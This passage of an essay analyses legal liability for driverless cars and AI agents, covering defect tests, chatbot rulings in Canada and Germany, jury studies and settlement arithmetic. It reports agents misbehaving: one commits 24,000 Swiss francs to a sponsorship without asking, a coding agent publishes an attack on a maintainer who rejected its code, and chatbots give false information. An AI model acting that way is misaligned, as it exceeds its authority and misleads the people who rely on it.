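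Plaintiffs can also choose their proposed fix after seeing the crash. In principle, jurors should consider only what the manufacturer could have known when it built the car. Marchant and Lindor argue that in practice an expert can nearly always name some small change that would have prevented the accident. They predict that the manufacturer will almost always lose, because the change would seem to cost so little compared with a death or a serious injury.

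A jury that reasons this way is mistaken, because it compares the cost of one $3,000 sensor with a $400,000 injury. The manufacturer can't know in advance which car will need the sensor, so it would have to buy a thousand of them, spending $3 million to prevent $1.6 million of harm. A good defense lawyer can explain that. Marchant and Lindor also wrote before anyone had reported an injury suit over a driverless car, so their "almost always" is a forecast based on older products.

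A fix that prevents one kind of crash can cause another. If the car braked hard whenever the sun washed out its camera, it would hit fewer pedestrians, but more drivers would rear-end it. A driver hurt that way could sue over the hard braking.

### Why a good average is not a defense

General Motors faced a conflict of this kind in the 1990s over its C/K pickup trucks. Plaintiffs said that mounting the fuel tank outside the frame made fires more likely when another vehicle hit the side. GM replied that its trucks were at least as safe overall as most vehicles, and that putting the tank anywhere else would lead to fires in other kinds of crash. According to Marchant and Lindor, juries largely rejected this argument, and one awarded $101 million in punitive damages. A Georgia appeals court later overturned that verdict.

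Sometimes the jury doesn't hear the comparison. In suits over all-terrain vehicles, judges have generally kept out evidence that snowmobiles and motorcycles are more dangerous, unless the plaintiff brought up accident statistics first. The evidence seems to help the defendant when jurors hear it. In one case, plaintiffs who had won still appealed because the judge had allowed the evidence, presumably believing that it had reduced their award.

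The rule also applies to people. A driver who runs a red light after thirty years without a crash is still liable, because the trial concerns that one act. A safe average can help a fleet meet the initial threshold, but negligence and defect claims concern the care required beyond it.

For a carmaker, though, this is a large change. Marchant and Lindor cite a federal study of 5,471 crashes in which drivers were the main cause of 93 percent and vehicles of about 2 percent. So a carmaker might now have to answer for two crashes out of 100. If driverless cars reduced those 100 crashes to 20, and the company had to answer for 15 of them, the roads would be far safer, but the company would face more than seven times as many claims.

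The maker of a driverless car might also face claims over crashes that somebody else started. The car can look in every direction at once, so a plaintiff can argue that it should have avoided almost any crash. In December 2017 a motorcyclist ran into a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt in San Francisco after the car began a lane change and then abandoned it. The police report blamed only the motorcyclist, but he sued GM, and GM settled. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken the case if a person had been driving the Bolt. They may be right, but the settlement terms are secret, and companies often settle weak claims to avoid legal fees.

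### Judging the machine as a driver

Some legal scholars would rather judge the machine's driving than its design. Ryan Abbott argued in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that once a supplier shows its machine is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the machine's actions under negligence. In the glare case, a jury would ask whether a reasonable driver would have braked in time. If not, the company would owe nothing, just as the human driver owed nothing. Abbott worries that holding machines to stricter liability than people discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines.

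Mark Geistfeld reaches a related result within product liability in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Because every car in a fleet runs the same software, Geistfeld judges the design by the whole fleet's performance. Under this proposal, a manufacturer would meet its duty regarding how its cars drive if testing showed them to be, on average, at least twice as safe as conventional cars and it gave adequate warnings. It would still be liable when a car malfunctioned.

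William Widen and Phil Koopman want a similar standard, but their aim is to help injured people. They propose that the law treat the computer as a driver with a human driver's duty of care and hold the manufacturer liable for any breach. A plaintiff could then win by showing that the car ran a red light. Proving a design defect usually takes expensive engineering experts, and few lawyers would hire them for a case worth $15,000, the median award in the car trials that plaintiffs won in 2005.

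The main objection to using a human standard as a ceiling on liability is that it excuses errors a machine could cheaply avoid. If a human driver would also have hit Elaine Herzberg, Uber would owe nothing for disabling the brakes. The manufacturer in the glare example would have no legal reason to spend $1 million on sensors that prevent $1.6 million of harm. Widen and Koopman's version avoids this problem because it also leaves product liability available.

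Abbott's proposal would also relieve companies of less liability than it seems to. A company would still pay for every error that no attentive person would make, such as driving into wet concrete, even if its fleet were very safe overall. Geistfeld's proposal would excuse more of these errors, but someone would have to decide, without enough miles driven to compare deaths, whether the testing shows a twofold improvement in safety.

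The defect test fits the risk-based rule for further care better than a human standard does, as long as juries count the cost of a fix across the whole fleet. If they compare only one person's injury with the price of one sensor, the test will require precautions that cost more than they save.

### When an agent speaks for a company

Software agents mostly cause harm through words and money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a bereavement fare after booking, which the airline did not allow, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions.

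The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, disagreed. It found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages and, according to Business Law Today, rejected the idea that customers should check one part of a website against another. Business Law Today also notes that the ruling was not a court decision.

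Air Canada would have had much the same problem if a call center employee had given the wrong advice. In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that the deployer answers for it just as a company already answers for the people it hires.

An employer is fully liable for its employees' negligence at work, so if a bank replaces a clerk with a software agent, a customer who loses $50,000 can still sue the bank. The legal change is much larger when an agent replaces people acting for themselves. When driverless taxis replace private cars, for instance, a company that can pay a whole $400,000 claim replaces drivers who often could not. Software agents that book people's travel or prepare their tax returns could bring a similar change, since people who make mistakes doing these tasks themselves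 usually have no company to sue.

### The German rulings

German courts have also refused to let companies blame the machine. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a beauty clinic whose chatbot had falsely told website visitors that its two celebrity doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to the judgment, published by the consumer group Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside firm had built it using only accurate material. The judges found that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for it, because after the complaint the clinic had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter.

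On May 28, 2026, a Munich court applied similar reasoning to Google (LG München I, 2026). A publishing house complained that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, associated it with subscription scams. The summary had confused the publisher with other companies, and none of the web pages it cited made that connection. German law had not required search engines to check the pages they link to until someone reported an obvious violation, because the internet would be unusable without search. The judges held that the summary was Google's own statement. They reasoned that Google could compare the summary with its sources and that people could search well without it. They rejected the argument that users know to check AI answers.

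This kind of liability requires no proof of carelessness, but it is less strict than that sounds. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but it awarded no damages. The publisher had complained to Google months earlier, and the judges left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Google must pay for every false sentence.

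It is too early to say that German courts are converging on this position, as *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) does. Four days after the Munich decision, another regional court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results about perfume imitations (LG Berlin II, 2026). The Berlin judges thought users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The two cases involved different legal claims, but the courts also disagreed about whose statement a summary is. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google plans to appeal the ruling against it, and the Hamm judges allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

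The question matters for a safety bar because an AI system can make so many errors. Schneier cites tests in which about 10 percent of Google's summaries contained mistakes and calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Most of the mistakes are also harmless. But a company that had to pay for each harmful mistake would need a far lower error rate than one that only has to correct the mistakes people report.

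### Dividing the blame between developer and deployer

The Hamm clinic was held responsible to the public for a chatbot that someone else built, but may be able to recover money from the builder under their contract. Marchant and Lindor expect the same pattern with cars. The injured person sues the manufacturer of the finished vehicle, which has the money and overall responsibility, and a component supplier is liable only if its own part was defective. A bank that builds a payments agent on another company's AI model is roughly in the position of the manufacturer, and the model's developer is roughly in that of the supplier.

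Contracts can leave a company paying much less than its share of the fault. Suppose a bank's AI agent sends $400,000 of a customer's money to a fraudster, and half the fault is the developer's because of a flaw in its model. The bank repays the customer and seeks $200,000 from the developer. But software contracts commonly limit what the vendor owes, often to about a year's fees. If those fees are $60,000, the bank bears the other $340,000, and the developer has much less reason to fix the flaw than if it owed the full $200,000.

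DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no American ruling comparable to those in Hamm and British Columbia. It describes a California law, AB 316, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault, so the bank and the developer can blame each other.

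*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes dividing the blame according to who planned the harmful step. In one example, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) while he slept. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao compares a user like Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor and is not normally liable for the contractor's methods. More of the responsibility would then fall on whoever built or deployed an agent that could make such a commitment without asking. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent authority to sign contracts, he would share the blame.

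If an agent abandons the user's goal altogether, Yao would release the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. If a professional follows an agent's bad advice, as when a lawyer files a brief citing cases the agent invented, liability would depend on whether the software made its uncertainty clear.

Yao derives a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers from this. The agent must get confirmation before any high-risk act, such as making a large payment or doing something that can't be undone. It must show its sources and uncertainty, and check during long tasks that it is still doing what the user wanted. The developer or deployer must keep tamper-evident records, and a court could hold missing records against whichever of them controlled the logging.

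An advantage of this standard is that a judge can check for a spending limit much more easily than evaluate a neural network. But the standard doesn't test error rates, so an agent could have all the required features and still pay more fraudsters than the clerk it replaced, especially if its user approves forty requests a day without reading them. The standard also needs a threshold for large payments, such as the $10,000 break-even point in the earlier example of human review.

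Yao's rule for agents that abandon their task has another weakness. It borrows from the law that an employer isn't liable when an employee goes off on business of their own. The victim can still sue that employee, but nobody can sue a software agent. If a court treated the bank as the user, the customer would have to prove a design defect against a developer she had never dealt with.

### Acts that nobody intended

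In the glare example, the machine's manufacturer pays where a human driver would not. For offenses that require intent, a machine's act can lead to less liability than a person's. A salesman who knowingly lies to a customer to get her money commits fraud. Suppose an AI sales agent makes the same false statement because similar statements have led to sales before. The customer may have a claim for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, but a prosecutor has to prove that somebody meant to deceive her. The manager asked only for more sales, the developer never knew about the statement, and the prosecutor can't charge the agent because it isn't a legal person.

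Replacing employees with software agents can reduce a company's criminal exposure. American federal courts can attribute an employee's intent to the company and convict it of a crime the employee committed in the course of its business. If a software agent does the employee's job, there may be no intent to attribute.

Some civil claims have the same gap. Yao describes a software maintainer who reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The person running the agent reportedly hadn't reviewed the post. If the target is a public figure, American defamation law requires proof that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and someone who never read the post didn't know it was false.

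*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests using the agent's observable behavior as evidence. Its pursuit of a goal would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for care. A court would then trace these to the choices of developers, deployers and users, without treating the AI as a person. Such evidence could help show that a developer built something dangerous, but it is much weaker as proof of a crime, because an agent's pursuit of a goal doesn't show that any human shared that goal.

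Recklessness fits many of these cases better. A manager who has read ten complaints about an agent's false statements and leaves it running is consciously ignoring a risk, which is enough for some offenses, though not for those that require an intent to deceive. The ten customers who complained would have, at most, a claim to recover their money.

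## How jurors and judges treat companies and machines

"Reasonable care" and "defect" leave room for judgment, so the cost of an injury can depend on what jurors or a judge think of the defendant. A driverless taxi company might pay extra because it is rich, because a machine was driving, or because its engineers once calculated the cost of a safety feature and decided against it. Researchers have tested each possibility with hypothetical cases, usually by changing one detail and comparing the verdicts.

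### Rich people and corporations

The belief that juries make rich defendants pay more comes partly from court records. Chin and Peterson (1985) studied more than 9,000 civil jury trials in Cook County, Illinois, between 1959 and 1979. As MacCoun (1996) recounts in *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries*, they found that juries awarded significantly more against companies and governments than against individuals, after adjusting for the plaintiff's injuries and other features of the case. When injuries were serious, juries were also more likely to find these defendants liable.

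These records can't show whether jurors were reacting to defendants' wealth, because companies and governments usually have more money than individuals. Some early experiments had the same problem. Wasserman and Robinson (1980) asked students to set damages against either Holden Industries, with assets of about $2 million, or Jack Holden, an uninsured family man earning $30,000 a year. The students awarded more against Holden Industries, but it was both richer and a company. Hans and Ermann (1989) changed only the name, from "Mr. Jones" to "the Jones Corporation". Their students held the corporation liable more often and awarded more against it, but they may well have assumed that it had more money.

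MacCoun separated the effect of a defendant's wealth from the effect of being a corporation by including a rich individual defendant. He recruited 256 people on jury duty in Ventura County, California, and gave each six injury cases. In one case, a repairman slips on spilled yogurt in a snack shop. Depending on the version, the defendant is a man who runs one small shop alone, a man who owns a chain of five profitable shops, or a corporation that owns the same five shops. MacCoun also varied the evidence. In the version with clear fault, a witness saw a customer report the spill 15 minutes before the fall.

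The jurors' verdicts and their confidence in them gave a liability score from 1 (certainly not liable) to 14 (certainly liable).

| Defendant | Fault unclear | Fault clear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor individual | 6.66 | 11.14 | 8.90 |
| Rich individual | 6.69 | 11.28 | 8.99 |
| Corporation | 7.67 | 11.60 | 9.59 |

The defendant's wealth made almost no difference. Being a corporation added 0.6 points, while clear evidence of fault added more than 4. Awards followed the same pattern, in that the corporation paid more than the rich man, who paid no more than the poor man. MacCoun calls the corporate effect "fairly small".

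This result has a weakness. The jurors thought the corporation was better able to pay than the rich man, although both had the same assets. When MacCoun adjusted for that belief, the corporate effect on liability disappeared, which makes the effect look like one of wealth after all. His best answer is that the jurors saw a far larger gap in wealth between the poor man and the rich man, and that gap didn't change their verdicts. This is fairly convincing, and he also cites an unpublished experiment by Hans that found the same pattern.

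In a second experiment, 209 people on jury duty read about a worker who fell ill after landscaping a property. The owner was developing the land either for his own use or for business. These are the average awards, counting a juror who found no liability as awarding zero:

| Defendant | Own use | Business use |
|---|---|---|
| Poor individual | $80,353 | $98,188 |
| Rich individual | $85,000 | $124,306 |
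| Corporation | $142,052 | $114,433 |

For land meant for the owner's own use, the corporation paid $57,000 more than the rich man. For business land, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Jurors apparently react to commercial activity as well as to corporate form, and both apply to a robotaxi company. The liability scores in this experiment did not differ significantly.

Only 11 awards in the whole experiment exceeded the $193,000 the worker had asked for, so the extra money doesn't mean that jurors were gouging the corporation. MacCoun suggests that jurors may go easy on individuals rather than being hard on companies. If so, awards against companies could be closer to the victim's real losses. But 55 percent of the jurors thought the worker had asked for too much, so his request is a poor measure of what he lost.

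Jurors may also expect more of a company. The law already adjusts reasonable care to a person's physical abilities, and MacCoun raises the possibility of a "reasonable corporation" standard. Such a standard could be good risk analysis. A man running a snack shop alone can't sweep the floor while he is serving a customer, but a store with 15 employees can send someone to do it. The precaution is a smaller burden for the larger store, so the Hand formula requires more care from that store. The same argument would justify expecting a taxi company to monitor its cars more closely than a private owner could.

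All of these awards were compensatory. With punitive damages, a wealth effect is often intended. Many states let jurors consider a defendant's wealth when they set punitive damages, on the theory that an award has to be large to deter a rich company.

### Why court records and experiments can differ

The experiments confirm the direction of the Cook County results but not their size. One reason is that the cases that reach a jury are unrepresentative. If a driver with a $30,000 policy causes a $400,000 injury, the victim's lawyer will probably settle for the $30,000, but the same injury caused by a company may go to trial. Trials against individuals therefore involve milder injuries or unusual disputes. Chin and Peterson adjusted for injuries, but two cases that both count as "serious" can still differ greatly.

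Lawyers also have reason to spend more on a case against a company. With $400,000 at stake, they can justify hiring a doctor and an economist to testify, and better evidence can produce a larger award even if the jurors have no feelings about companies.

The experiments also differ from real trials. MacCoun's jurors decided alone, and deliberation can either shrink or amplify a bias. They also read short summaries, without seeing a badly injured plaintiff or an uncomfortable executive on the witness stand. MacCoun says that mock trials are suited to finding and explaining an effect but can't establish how large it is in real trials. A company forecasting its legal costs needs to know that size, so it would do better to look at what similar companies have paid.

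### When a machine was driving

Comparing a driverless taxi company with a private driver mixes the effect of the machine with the effect of the company. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, avoided this by inventing a taxi company that owned both driverless and human-driven cars. In their case, a taxi hits a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building blinds either the human driver or the car's sensors. They gave the case to 967 judges, nearly all trial judges, at training conferences in the United States and Canada. The judges read that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates.

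In the first study, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had just glanced at her phone. She was not seriously hurt, and the judges divided the fault between her and the taxi. In the second study, the pedestrian was in a crosswalk and suffered a severe concussion with lasting memory problems. The company admitted liability, so the judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering.

| | Human driver | Self-driving car |
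|---|---|---|
| Average share of fault assigned to the taxi | 43% | 52% |
| Judges who assigned the taxi at least half the fault | 51% | 67% |
| Average award | $256,000 | $330,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges awarding nothing | 21 | 9 |
| Judges awarding $1 million or more | 15 | 23 |

In the states these judges came from, a pedestrian who bears most of the blame recovers nothing. The pedestrian was therefore almost a third more likely to recover anything when the taxi was self-driving. Under California's rule, which has no such cutoff, the same division of fault would raise the average payment by about a fifth.

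The damages are harder to interpret. The typical judge awarded the same amount in both versions, and the difference in average awards came from very low and very high awards. A company that faces hundreds of claims pays about the average per claim, so the extremes matter to it. But a few judges can shift an average a long way, and the difference in million-dollar awards could be chance. Rachlinski and Wistrich still found a significant difference with a method that gives extreme awards less weight. This is good evidence that the machine raised awards, but weak evidence for the 29 percent figure.

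Awards also varied with the judges' politics. Judges who identified as Republicans awarded an average of $172,000 against the human driver and $365,000 against the machine, while Democrats awarded an average of $409,000 and $430,000.

Some of the extra fault may be legally justified. As in the earlier glare example, a manufacturer can owe damages where a careful driver would not, because its engineers had time to choose a better sensor. Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that judges might reasonably think this way. The higher damages are much harder to defend, because the company had already admitted liability and the concussion was the same. Some judges may have assumed that a car with blinded sensors hit her at a higher speed, though the description gave no reason to think so. Others may have added some punishment to an award meant only as compensation.

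If both effects applied to the same California claim, a taxi company would pay about 1.56 times as much for a machine's error as for a driver's (52/43 × 330/256). This is a rough estimate because the two studies involved different injuries. With Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes, and each crash costing 1.56 times as much, the company would pay about 28 percent of what it would pay with average human drivers. It would pay more than with those drivers only if its fleet reduced injury crashes by less than about 36 percent.

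### How far to trust these results

Members of the public respond much as the judges did. According to Rachlinski and Wistrich's review of earlier research, Zhang and colleagues gave people six accident scenarios, and in five of them people blamed the automated system more than a human who did the same thing. The exception was a crash that the driver had some chance to anticipate. In four experiments by Liu and Du, people also thought the victim of an automated car deserved more compensation than the victim of a human driver.

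Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment, with 2,647 participants. People blamed autonomous vehicles more than human drivers when the description omitted the details of the accident. They also heavily blamed others connected with an autonomous vehicle, such as the car company, but not those connected with a human driver. Because a trial supplies days of detail, the gap in blame might be smaller in court than in a one-paragraph story.

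A real defendant would also have a lawyer, who could show the jury the car's video and explain how rarely the company's cars hit anyone. That might win sympathy, or it might lead jurors to expect a machine that never fails. The judges in Rachlinski and Wistrich's study read that the machine was no safer than a human, so their answers don't show how they would treat a fleet with a much better record than human drivers.

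The judges also responded to details that should not have mattered. In Minnesota and Texas, the researchers gave the human driver a name. Judges assigned an average of 39 percent of the fault to Brad, 43 percent to DeShawn, 47 percent to Bonnie and 52 percent to the machine. The difference between Bonnie and the machine could be chance. A woman's name may have had an effect similar to that of a machine driver, so these results do not show that machines face unique hostility in court.

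The responses are also becoming dated. Rachlinski and Wistrich surveyed their Texas judges between 2017 and 2021, when few people had ridden in a driverless taxi. The penalty could fade as people become familiar with the technology, though one notorious crash could bring it back.

### When a person shares control

When a person and a machine share the driving, people shift blame toward the person. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people about cars with a main driver and a backup that could take over. The arrangements included a machine driving under a person's supervision, as with Tesla's Autopilot, and a person driving with a machine that could intervene. A pedestrian died in every scenario.

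When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, people blamed the one that made it, and it didn't matter much which it was. When both failed to avoid the pedestrian, people blamed the human more. The car and its maker received an average blame rating of 75.6 when the car was fully autonomous, 59.5 when a person was supervising the machine, and 48.5 when a person was driving with the machine as backup. The effect disappeared in dilemmas where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

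Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, found that people mostly blamed the human for crashes that happened after a car's AI had handed over control, sometimes only moments earlier. About 30 people read 16 crash reports and rated fault from 0 (definitely the human) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average was 12.5. It was also 12.5 when Avery replaced "the AI" with its developers, and 15.4 with the company that built the AI.

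Blame depends on more than who acts last. In another of Avery's experiments, 130 participants read about a judge who followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000, where $5,000 might have been more usual. Half read that the recommendation came from an AI, and they blamed the judge more than the AI. The others read that it came from a human expert, and they blamed the judge and the expert about equally.

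After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, a grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide, even though Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking.

Keeping a person nominally in charge can lower a company's liability if that person is a customer, but it does little if the person is an employee, because an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work. When jurors blame a car's owner for failing to supervise it, that share of the fault doesn't go back to the manufacturer. A robotaxi company can't shift fault this way because nobody is at the wheel. Manufacturers of cars that owners must supervise can still be found liable, as the 2025 Florida verdict against Tesla showed.

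This gives the makers of supervised systems less reason to improve them, even though people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine they have been watching for an hour. Awad and colleagues warn that if juries set the standards for these cars, the standards may be too weak.

### Who gets the blame for a software agent

People also shift blame from the user to an AI agent when the agent decides more for itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI that makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. When the user told it to hack the accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method, the user's rating fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

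When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the losses. They held the user less responsible as a result, but not the AI. So the more freedom an agent has, the more its developer should expect to be held responsible. But participants did not generally judge the AI more harshly for being a machine. When the roles were swapped, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking, participants consistently judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI that made the same contribution. The results from driverless cars may not carry over to software.

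A court can't order an AI to pay, so someone else has to bear any blame that jurors assign to it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how 199 American participants would reassign that blame. Their cases included an AI that deleted a business's data and a scam that used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it, then divided it again after learning that the AI could not legally bear any.

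About 36 percent of participants had given the AI some of the blame. Three of them initially divided the blame in the same way in a case about a leaked manuscript: 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The first then moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second increased the other parties' shares in proportion. The third raised the victim's share to 25 percent and cut the deployer's to 30.

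Suppose the victim lost $100,000 and each defendant pays only its own share. Under the first participant's answer, the victim can recover $90,000, including $55,000 from the deployer. Under the third participant's answer, the victim can recover $75,000, including $30,000 from the deployer.

Some blame moved from the AI to the victim or the user in 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI. Most of this shift came from people increasing everyone's share roughly in proportion, as the second participant did. Only 27 percent went further. Since most answers never blamed the AI, this larger shift affected only about 7 percent of all answers, but it favors the company.

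When the wrongdoer is an employee, the law counts the employee's share of the fault as the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64 percent crossed the state's 60 percent threshold for making one defendant liable for the whole award. A court that treated a software agent like an employee would add the agent's share to the deployer's.

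### The Pinto memorandum

A company's own safety analysis can also count against it. The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. In the popular story, Ford calculated that compensating burned customers would be cheaper than an $11 repair. MacCoun repeats the core of this story in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, writing that Ford rejected an $11 alteration to each Pinto because of a cost-benefit analysis.

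Ford prepared the memorandum behind the story in 1973 for federal regulators, who were considering a rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. It dealt with rollovers, not the rear-end collisions in the story, and covered a year's sales of cars and light trucks by the whole American industry.

| Item | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 | $137.5 million |
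| Deaths prevented | 180 × $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 × $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 × $700 | $1.5 million |
| Total benefit | | $49.5 million |

The $200,000 was the federal safety agency's estimate of what a road death cost society, not Ford's forecast of what it would pay in court. The memorandum was therefore closer to a risk-based analysis than to the liability-based one in the popular story.

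The memorandum's analysis was poor by today's standards because its $200,000 value for a prevented death mostly measured lost earnings. With its other figures kept the same, the change would have been worth making at any value above about $690,000. The Department of Transportation now uses a value of over $13 million, or roughly $1.8 million in 1973 money, which would reverse the memorandum's conclusion.

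The most famous Pinto verdict didn't depend on the 1973 memorandum, which the trial judge kept out of evidence. Richard Grimshaw was 13 when another car hit the Pinto he was riding in and it burst into flames. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The jurors had other good grounds for anger. According to the appeal court's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), they saw a Ford document recommending that the company delay a fuel-tank protection for two years to save $20.9 million. They also heard that crash tests had revealed the danger and that fixes would have cost a few dollars a car.

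### Do jurors punish the calculation?

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people who were badly burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The judge later reduced the award to about $1.1 billion. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, says the award arose partly because GM had explicitly analyzed the risk of fires and the cost of changing the design. He wanted to know whether the analysis itself provokes jurors, which is hard to tell from a real trial because they are also reacting to a dangerous car and terrible injuries.

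Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a story about a car accident. The stories differed in whether the company had analyzed the risk beforehand, and how. Even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely, and weighing risks against costs made them more likely. When the company used a higher value of life, as government agencies do, participants imposed a larger penalty.

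Viscusi's last result doesn't fit the defense that jurors are punishing companies for placing too low a value on life, though that would explain much of the anger at Ford. A company that values a life at $5 million will buy more safety than one that values it at $1 million, so jurors with this motive should have punished it less. Viscusi thinks the company's figure acts as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates toward it. A juror who wants the penalty to hurt may feel it has to exceed the value the company put on a life.

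Another defense is that jurors are punishing concealment. A company that has done the analysis knows about the danger, and if it says nothing, its customers can't protect themselves. The law partly supports this defense, because punitive damages usually require proof that the defendant knowingly disregarded a serious risk, and an internal analysis can be the best proof of what it knew. But this is a reason for companies to warn people, not to stop doing the analysis. The defense is also less persuasive for driverless taxis, because a warning does little to help pedestrians protect themselves.

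People may also dislike cost-benefit calculation itself. Avery cites research by Everett, Pizarro and Crockett in which people had less trust in decision-makers who reached a moral decision by calculating costs and benefits than in those who agonized over it. If this dislike is the cause, presentation should matter. In Viscusi's later *Punitive Damages* (2002), mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the award varied with how the analysis was presented at trial.

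These experiments probably overstate the danger in an ordinary case. Courts rarely award punitive damages, and judges often cut the largest awards. Some scholars also reject the broader conclusion that juries are bad at judging risk. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputes Hastie and Viscusi's claim that jurors set punitive damages poorly because accidents seem more predictable after they happen.

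### What a company should write down

A small chance of a huge award can change what a company does. In the glare example, the $3 million sensors would fail a risk analysis because they cost $1.4 million more than the harm they prevent. Suppose the company would compensate the victims either way, but a memo recording its decision might also lead to a $20 million punitive award. If the chance of that award is more than 7 percent, the company would save money on average by buying the sensors.

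The company could save even more by never writing the memo. That is the worst outcome for safety, because a company that doesn't look for cheap precautions will miss some of them, and the analysis might have shown that $1,000 sensors were well worth the price.

Skipping the analysis isn't a reliable defense either. Plaintiffs' lawyers can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath, and a company that did no analysis has to explain why. California's safety-case requirement makes robotaxi companies put a good deal in writing anyway.

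A company can reduce the danger by comparing injuries with injuries where it can do so honestly. A memo on harder braking can compare the pedestrian injuries prevented with the injuries from extra rear-end crashes, without assigning a dollar value to either. The cost of the $3 million sensors might also lead to injuries if higher fares sent passengers back to human drivers. Jurors may find that argument easier to accept than a dollar figure, but the company shouldn't make it without evidence that fares would rise enough to have that effect.

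When a company really does have to choose between spending money and preventing injuries, it should use the government's current value of life and keep a record of the precautions it bought. Viscusi's results suggest that using a high value could increase a punitive award, but a low value would lead the company to skip worthwhile precautions and would be very hard to defend in front of the family of someone who died.

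Firms that use software agents will produce similar documents. The firm described earlier has a person check only its agent's payments above $10,000. If the agent sends $8,000 of a customer's money to a stranger, the customer's lawyer can show jurors that the firm knew this would happen to somebody and saved $5 by not checking. Viscusi's 2000 experiment involved car accidents, and jurors may be less offended by a price on lost money than by a price on a life. The firm would still be in a much better position if the same document promised to refund such losses and the customer had already been paid.

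## Pricing a claim: settlements, insurance limits and punitive damages

A company estimating the cost of an injury should start with settlements, because juries decide few claims. The settlement amount depends on what both sides expect from a jury, the defendant's insurance, its reluctance to show its documents in open court and the small chance of punitive damages.

### The settlement range

A plaintiff should refuse any offer below what she expects to gain from a trial. Call her chance of winning p, the average award if she wins D, and her cost of going through a trial Cp. The defendant expects to lose the same p × D and to spend Cd on its own lawyers. It may also pay an extra amount, X, to avoid a precedent that later plaintiffs could use or the disclosure of embarrassing documents. The two limits are:

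Plaintiff's minimum = p × D − Cp

Defendant's maximum = p × D + Cd + X

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian. She has $400,000 of losses and a 70 percent chance, p, of winning at trial. If she wins, the jury has a 25 percent chance of awarding $250,000, a 50 percent chance of awarding $400,000 and a 25 percent chance of awarding $750,000, for an average of $450,000. One winning verdict in forty also includes $2 million in punitive damages, which adds $50,000 to the average. Her expected award if she wins, D, is $500,000, and the expected value of her claim, p × D, is $350,000.

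A trial would cost her $80,000 and the company $120,000. She should accept anything above $270,000, and the company should pay anything up to $470,000, before counting X.

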